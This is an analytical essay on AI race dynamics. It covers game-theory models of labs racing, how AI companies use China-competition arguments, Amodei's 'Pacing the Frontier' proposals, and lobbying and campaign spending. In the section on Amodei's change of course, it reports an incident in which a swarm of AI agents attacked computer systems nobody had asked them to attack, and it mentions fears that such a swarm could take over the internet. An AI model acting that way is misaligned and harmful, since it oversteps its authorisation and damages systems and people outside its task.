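*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models three labs that either race or agree on a pace during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. In the model, racing labs use 50%, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

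The labs go faster than the common rule because arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk, while removing it after the other cause closes 39%, for an average of 65%. That average falls to 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

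These figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share.

That strength is the part of the model closest to a belief that rhetoric could change, because it measures how much winning the prize depends on being early. At the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the contest is twice as decisive, labs put 95% of their computing power into research and the risk reaches 81%. If it is half as decisive, they put in 8% and the risk is 49%. Persuading labs that being first decides everything could therefore raise the risk considerably.

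The race in this model arises without a foreign rival, as the labs compete for commercial leadership at home. This supports the explanation that business rivalry alone could weaken safety. The model also shows why a lab might feel unable to slow down by itself. If one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the other two reduce research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. If all the labs raise safety work from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they also speed up, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to slow the race.

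### Whether greater danger slows a race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds conditions under which danger would lead two competing firms to slow down. In the model, each firm can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. At low levels of danger, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together. At intermediate levels, both racing and keeping a safe pace are possible. With one set of values from the paper, this middle range covers hazard rates from 0.5 to 1. At high levels, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but a cautious strategy still is.

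In this middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At a hazard rate of 0.9, if the rival will never slow down, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing. If the rival would slow down too, both would do better by slowing down. A widely believed claim that China will never slow down could therefore cause a race, even if both sides would have preferred restraint.

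Two of the results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues. If each firm loses more from the other's progress, restraint becomes possible at lower levels of danger (at least when the hazard rate is constant), because the firms gain less when both race. Secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Firms in this model can use information to check on each other, whereas teams in the older model choose once and cannot respond, so they can use it only to judge how close the race is.

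*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. Two players decide whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy pays the cost of deployment and, if the AGI is safe, takes its whole value. If the AGI is unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe. A player that waits is just as exposed as one that goes first, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice between them.

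Suppose the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 200. Going first beats waiting once the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is profitable on average only above 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the cost of catastrophe doubles, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 112.5, which widens the range where players have reason to deploy first even though they expect to lose by it.

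A player that considers its rival careless has an even stronger reason to hurry. In the same example, a player that thinks its rival's AGI has only a 75% chance of being safe would deploy an AGI with no economic value, just to stop the rival from going first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the harm a catastrophe would cause. The claim that Chinese developers would be reckless could therefore have the most effect on companies that sincerely worry about safety.

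These papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a player waits. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may slow down in response to each other. Tan makes a similar point about a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to race before the race begins, and a large enough shared loss can make cooperation stable. If waiting can prevent a deployment, the size of the catastrophe again affects a player's choice.

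In Tan's example, either of two remedies would remove the suicide region. The second player could receive about 44% of the AGI's value, or whoever deploys unsafe AGI could be liable for 400, twice each player's cost of catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money against a global disaster, but even a smaller liability would delay deployment somewhat.

The last of these models is about governments. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either pauses, with no risk of losing control, or races, with a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. The answer depends on how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. Two of the researchers hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition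 on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.

When the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and the technology is fairly predictable, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. A state will join its rival in a pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if that ratio is at least 8.9. Between the two thresholds, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. If the loser still gets 30% of the benefits, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

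"Winner takes all" rhetoric therefore has a measurable effect if governments believe it. A state that puts the cost of losing control at 1.2 would join a pause if it expected the loser to get 30%, but not if it expected the loser to get nothing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments act on perceived costs, and argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, polls and new safety institutes, though most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Their model treats the cost as objective, and they leave differing beliefs for later work.

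### Does safety cost speed?

In all of these models, a developer gives up speed to gain safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, examines this assumption. It holds if a company could have developed its product faster by spending its safety money on something else. But customers may pay more for a reliable product, and accidents bring lawsuits and damage a company's reputation. Being first may not be worth much either, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and companies may have to keep working to stay ahead, with no finish line. Askell and colleagues therefore present their argument as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios.

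They also ask why drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety, even though those companies want to reach the market quickly too. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive for the companies themselves. If so, lenient regulation could make competition more dangerous even if no company becomes more hostile or more afraid of losing.

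Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety while still competing on other things:

- They trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating.
- They all lose a lot if everyone cheats.

Race rhetoric could weaken at least two of these by reducing trust and making the gains from cheating look larger. Talk of a shared catastrophe could strengthen the last one. One strategy they recommend is correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development.

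None of the models measures rhetoric. They include no speakers or audiences, and researchers choose the values for enmity, the prize and the rival's strength. The models can show that halving Alder's perceived lead would halve its safety, but not that any speech, advertisement or letter changed what a real developer believed. They also leave out the legislators and investors in the middle of the chain, so they mainly describe the shorter route, in which developers cut safety because of their own beliefs.

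Experiments could fill part of this gap. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a race game that lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, a player chooses safe or unsafe development, and unsafe choices add to the risk that the winner suffers a setback. The experiment varies the level of risk. A version that varied what players read about their rival would test whether race rhetoric makes them choose unsafe development.

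## What AI companies say about competition with China

AI companies have warned American officials about China since at least 2017. If legislators or developers now believe that China is about to win, those warnings could be one source of that belief. But companies have used the same warning to ask for very different things, some of which contradict each other.

### How the argument spread

*Mainframes*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to count this kind of language. It examined more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It looked for passages that described AI as a competition, such as an arms race, a new Cold War or a battle for talent, and recorded whether each passage used the comparison to explain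 events, used it to argue for a change, or criticized it.

In most passages, race rhetoric was used to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to argue for a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The number of articles with race rhetoric grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan.

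The study covers more than race rhetoric, since it would also count a description of two companies battling for talent. Its coverage ends three years before ChatGPT's release, and it includes no lobbying documents. Executives, senators and military officials were all using the comparison by 2019, so a count can't show which of them persuaded the others.

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China set out a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on how technology companies have used the race argument. The paper uses speeches, documents and interviews rather than a sample, so it can establish that companies made the argument, but not how often they asked for the same things on other grounds.

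In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting American work on facial recognition would let them get ahead. In 2016, he had been courting the Chinese government and had gone jogging around Tiananmen Square.

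The AI Now Institute recounts that by 2021, technology firms had also used the argument about competition with China against being broken up. Companies were using it against privacy and competition rules well before 2024, when California considered the first American bill to require safety testing of powerful AI models.

Defense companies cited competition with China when they asked for government money. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Scale and Palantir pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Officials had already made the same argument to companies. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

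### Four uses of one argument

The requests that companies attach to the argument fall into four groups.

| Use | Reasoning | Companies that have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate us less | Rules slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on | Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Restrict China | China will catch up if it can buy American technology | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Let us sell abroad | Countries that can't buy American technology will buy Chinese technology | Nvidia, OpenAI |
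| Fund us | China is spending heavily, so America must too | OpenAI, Scale AI, Palantir |

OpenAI appears in every row largely because of one document, its response to the White House's early 2025 request for suggestions for the AI Action Plan. The White House (2025) later published more than 10,000 comments, and AI companies were a small part of those who replied. Just Security compared submissions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with others from think tanks, business groups and news publishers.

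Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, referred to China, its government or its ruling party 33 times in 15 pages (counting a phrase like "CCP-led China" once). Sorting these references by the request they support gives the following result:

| Request | References | What Lehane wrote about China |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | 3 | State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and China spies on American companies |
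| New export rules | 11 | America should keep its AI from China and win customers elsewhere before China does |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted material | 6 | Chinese developers will use the material whatever the law says |
| Infrastructure | 3 | Money that America fails to attract will go to projects backed by China |
| Faster government adoption of AI | 1 | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its own government |
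| No single request | 9 | China is determined to lead by 2030, and relying on DeepSeek's models is risky |

Transformer is right that China comes up in support of every proposal, but the references are spread very unevenly. A third of them concern exports, and it would be hard to discuss export controls without mentioning China. Only three concern state laws, and one of those supports a request for classified intelligence about threats. The number of references is a poor guide to how much an argument matters, since the request about state laws was probably the most important one for safety. Lehane wanted companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government to receive liability protection and exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models.

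Lehane made his most dramatic claim about copyright. If Chinese developers could use all the data they wanted and American ones lost the protection of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, then "the race for AI is effectively over." This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the submission, in which he wrote that America was still ahead and listed energy, talent and money among the things China could quickly marshal. If all of those matter, access to data is unlikely to decide the race by itself.

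The count also can't show whether Lehane believed any of this. He began by quoting Trump's executive order on sustaining America's "global dominance" in AI, the order under which the White House had asked for comments. A company writing to the White House had good reason to use that language, whether or not it was sincere. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. That is one person's impression, but a company that shared it would mention China in support of almost anything. A decision in OpenAI's favor wouldn't show that these references had persuaded anyone either, because the administration had announced its goal before Lehane wrote.

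Google asked for some of the same things, including federal preemption of state laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material, but complained that existing export rules overburdened American cloud companies. Anthropic wanted stricter chip controls, government testing of models for national security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new electrical capacity by 2027. Relief from state laws was not among its main requests.

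### Selling chips to win, or withholding them

Anthropic and Nvidia both say America must win the AI race with China, but they want opposite policies on chip exports. Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before joining Anthropic, said in Senate testimony in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world."

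Part of the disagreement is about what winning means. In ChinaTalk's interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra distinguished between races to build the most capable models, to spread a country's technology around the world, and to adopt AI at home. Someone who cares mainly about having the most capable models would see selling chips to China as reckless, because Chinese developers would use them to train their own models, while someone who cares mainly about market share would object that a ban hands Nvidia's customers to Huawei. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took the market-share view and defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack." Phenomenal World (2025) describes a broader shift toward this view, as American technology companies reached the limits of what they could earn under export controls and looked for customers abroad.

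The definition doesn't determine the policy, though. Chhabra also wants to spread American technology and thinks export controls help with that. Lehane wanted both policies and proposed keeping China in the lowest tier of Biden's export rules while moving many more countries into the top tier and removing that tier's caps on computing power.

Each company's position fits its business. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese developers. But Anthropic has also given up some sales. According to Chhabra, since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions, wherever those companies operate. A willingness to lose customers is better evidence of sincerity than speeches are, although it is unclear how many customers Anthropic lost.

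The belief that America must win the AI race with China can lead an official to allow chip sales or to ban them. A company that persuades an official of this belief gains little unless it also persuades them that granting its request would help America win.

### Is China racing?

Most versions of the race argument include at least one of three claims: that China is trying to build AGI first, that it is close enough to succeed, and that whoever builds it first will gain lasting power over everyone else.

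The evidence for the first claim is weak. China left AGI out of its main AI strategy, and in its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, it committed only to "explore development paths" for AGI. Transformer adds that Beijing has not tried to concentrate the country's computing power, which a serious state project would have to do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the Communist Party still judges AI mainly by what it can do for the party's economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

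Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Chinese developers are racing in other ways, to make AI cheaper, more widely used and better integrated into machines. He attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on the industry. If a chip shortage is one of those constraints, the developers' current behavior is weaker evidence of what they would do with more chips. Supporters of export controls could cite Chan's observation as a sign that the controls are working.

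The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. A secret government program might not appear in public plans. The evidence counts against a national crash program like the one Altman described in 2017, but it can't show that nobody in China is trying to build AGI.

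The claim that China is close has much better support, some of it from critics of the race argument. Graylin, who draws on 35 years of helping American companies build technology businesses in China, wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Part of their appeal is the price, which Graylin puts at about a tenth of what leading American models cost.

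The gap looks far wider when measured in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate from Anthropic's May paper that Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to chip smuggling and to Chinese use of American computing power in foreign data centers. *America First*, a commentary on proposals to slow AI, goes further and describes the United States as the only country that can produce a frontier model. These positions are partly compatible, because a company that learns from the leader can stay only a few months behind with much less computing power, though it may not be able to overtake the leader.

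The third claim is a prediction that AI will take over AI research, so that a small lead grows until no rival can catch up. Graylin doubts this, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and that the best AI model changes often. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, similarly argues that neither country can achieve real dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", but in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* he considers it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely. His main objection is that acting on the story could make it come true.

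Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a cycle of American controls and Chinese retaliation. Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

The commercial and technological rivalry is real and the lead in model quality is small, but there is little sign of a Chinese government race to AGI. This most weakens the argument of companies that want less regulation, because they assume that China would press ahead if America slowed down. Graylin points out that China regulates AI heavily, reviews models before public release, and requires its companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia's argument is less affected, since it depends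 only on Huawei wanting to sell chips to the same customers.

### From racing to pacing

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that substantially slowing AI was untenable. He argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Eight months later, he called for AI companies to slow down.

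*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The employees wrote that every company and every country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Companies had usually cited competition between countries as a reason to go faster, but the employees described it as an obstacle to safety that governments should try to remove.

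Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing course that September. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. And in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

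1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Both of Amodei's reasons concern the growing danger of the technology. He did not write that Beijing had become more trustworthy or had fallen further behind. His reasoning resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which greater danger can make restraint possible.

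In the essay, Amodei still warned that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. But he now used the rivalry with China to set limits on a slowdown, which would have to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." Only the third step needs China's agreement. The first two can go ahead as long as the United States is far enough in front, so its lead provides time to work on safety. Trump had used the lead in the opposite way in May.

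*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories, but described other forces still pushing them to accelerate. One such force was President Trump, whose declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues cite from a newspaper report published two days after the essay. They also quote an August essay by Zuckerberg, who wanted "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals," which combines two of the four uses. If Trump had only been repeating what the leading developers told him, he would be expected to have softened his language when they did. He may have been listening to other companies, or he may have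 held the view himself.

Self-interest is as hard to rule out in Amodei's proposal as in the earlier texts. Karpf notes that when Amodei made it, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of progress could protect the leading company, just as lighter regulation could help one that is behind.

Other critics objected to Amodei's position on China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asked which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of promoting an AI cold war and quoted him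 describing his own position on China as "hawkish". According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

Amodei returned to the subject in November, when Anthropic also delayed training its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside companies. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and govern the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI, first because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," but also because of its benefits and because he thought it could be built safely. He restated the third step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls."

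In these essays, Amodei no longer uses China as a reason to reject a slowdown, but he still uses it to support chip controls and to oppose a full pause. China may be reluctant to accept this combination, because slowing down while the United States withholds chips would mean accepting second place, much as the Baruch Plan would have for the Soviet Union. Amodei can reply that without the controls, the United States would not have enough of a lead to slow down.

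By December, his position on a pause had become more conditional. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support one if it was verifiable and included China. Under those terms, China could prevent a pause by refusing to join, and American officials could prevent one if they doubted that China's compliance could be verified.

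## Lobbying reports and campaign money

Besides making public statements, AI companies pay lobbyists to make their case to officials in private, and some give money to groups that campaign in elections. American law requires companies to disclose part of this activity, but the disclosures reveal much more about the money than about the companies' arguments.

### What a lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs lobbyists must file a report with Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The company estimates its lobbying costs to the nearest $10,000 and lists the bills and other issues it lobbied on under general subject codes, such as DEF for defense. It also names its lobbyists and the parts of government they contacted. It doesn't have to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill, which officials its lobbyists met, or what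 they argued.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter uses seven issue codes, covering computers, science, defense, health, consumer safety, energy and labor. Under computers alone, it lists twelve numbered bills on subjects from chip exports to children's online safety. Seven lobbyists worked on these issues and contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives Anthropic's total for the quarter as $1.97 million. Because companies report only a single sum, outsiders cannot tell how much of this Anthropic spent on any one issue, such as chip exports.

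The report does not contain the word "China", although Dario Amodei calls his position on China hawkish. The closest entries are phrases such as "export controls" and "national security". Nvidia, which wants looser controls, could use the same phrases to describe its lobbying.

The report also lists the Pentagon's purchasing and its policy on acceptable uses of AI, but no contact with the Pentagon. Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting in early 2026 over how the military could use Anthropic's models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Lawyers and executives may have handled the dispute instead of lobbyists.

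The law generally treats someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client. Few chief executives meet that test, so phone calls like those Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made to Trump in May 2026 may not appear in any report. Public speeches and publications, testimony to Congress and replies to an official request for comments don't count as lobbying contacts. These exemptions cover Alexandr Wang's newspaper advertisement, Tarun Chhabra's Senate testimony and OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan. Researchers who compare public race rhetoric with reported lobbying spending are therefore looking largely at different activities.

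### What six companies spent

The advocacy group Public Citizen found that more than one in four U.S. federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, as Moore (2026) reports in *AI Boom on K Street*. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

Six of the companies spent the following amounts on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars:

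| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Google | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Most of the 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic's come from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and OpenAI's from the data company Legis1. For early 2026, Anthropic's own filing (Anthropic, 2026) reports $1.56 million, Tech Oversight's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* gives the sums for Microsoft and Nvidia, and Axios gives the rest. The second-quarter figures come from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), except those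 for Google and Microsoft, which come from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

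POGO's total isn't comparable with the figures in the table. An increase of 23% to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have included the separate reports that outside lobbying firms file for their clients, and adding those can count the same payment twice. Estimates for larger companies differ too. Issue One puts lobbying spending by Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $5.3 million for the second quarter instead of $3.6 million. For all of 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Alphabet's spending at $13.1 million, while an Issue One report covered by Raw Story puts it at $16.6 million. Comparing one source's figures over time is therefore more reliable than comparing figures from different sources.

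Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025, and OpenAI spent nearly twice as much. But these sums are small beside the companies' revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts OpenAI's at $10 billion, citing a person familiar with the matter. Even if the two companies had paid all of POGO's $7.5 million, which is about what Anthropic took in every hour, it would have been less than 0.03% of their combined revenue for that quarter.

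Lobbying costs so little that a company could justify it even if it seldom worked. But if companies could reliably buy policies worth billions for a few million dollars, they should be spending far more. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) examines this puzzle and concludes that campaign contributions mostly don't buy policy. In about three-quarters of the estimates it reviews, contributions had no significant effect on legislators' votes or had the opposite of the expected effect.

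### Groups that campaign in elections

AI companies and their backers have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Much of it goes to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Some goes to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in donations to both kinds of group before the 2026 midterms in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

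Leading the Future, the best-known group that wants lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. The group's leaders said laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the AI race.

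Most of the advertisements that voters saw were about subjects other than the race with China. An affiliate of Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which sells software to the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was among Leading the Future's backers. The group apparently expected the China argument to appeal more to donors and policymakers than to Democratic voters in Manhattan. If so, its money could have influenced the election without the China argument persuading any voters.

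Meta set up its own super PACs, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Meta defended the effort partly by saying that state legislators could help keep America ahead in technology. State races are a sensible target for a company worried about state laws. This spending does not appear in Meta's federal lobbying reports.

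The American Edge Project, a nonprofit that Facebook helped launch in 2020, used the China argument much more openly. The group warned in advertisements that new antitrust laws against American technology companies would strengthen China. Viewers could easily have missed the connection to Facebook, and a warning about China may sound more credible from a group with a patriotic name than from a company facing a breakup.

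Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). That is about twenty times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which relies on voluntary employee donations of up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

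POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic's donations show that this is an exaggeration. Both sides also use the race argument. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, it said the group would support policies including export controls to preserve America's advantage over authoritarian rivals. Some critics also think Anthropic has commercial motives for supporting regulation. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors."

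### What the elections showed

Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher. According to Earle, Anthropic-affiliated groups had put $10 million behind Bores, including $3 million from Public First Action, while Leading the Future and other groups attacked him. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Lasher also had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman who held the seat. One race can't show how many votes the advertisements changed.

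Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that the industry's groups did poorly in the November general election and groups favoring safety rules did well. It also concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This makes the results weak evidence about either side's arguments. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that had backed more Republicans would have lost more races regardless of its advertisements.

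Counting victories can mislead even in a quieter year, because a group can improve its record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. A better test would compare candidates who had similar chances before the advertising began. It would still miss any effect on legislators who never faced a hostile advertisement. For example, a state senator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor a testing bill.

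### Channels of influence

Lobbying and donations are only some of the ways in which companies influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that industry influence could produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. They most often mentioned these channels:

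| Channel | Experts who mentioned it | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby and otherwise press officials directly |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence research, for example through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Control what officials and the public can learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for the industry |
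| Media capture | 7 | Influence news coverage |

Race rhetoric mainly sets the agenda by encouraging officials to ask whether a rule will slow America down before they ask whether it will prevent harm. Lobbying reports cover only part of advocacy, so if the experts are right about which channels matter, a researcher who relied on lobbying totals would miss much of race rhetoric's influence.

Each number is a count of the people who mentioned a channel and doesn't measure the channel's power. The study helps identify possible routes of influence, but 17 interviews can't show how often any of them changed a policy. Experts in a small field also read each other's work, so fifteen mentions of agenda-setting are not fifteen independent observations.

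### What lobbying buys

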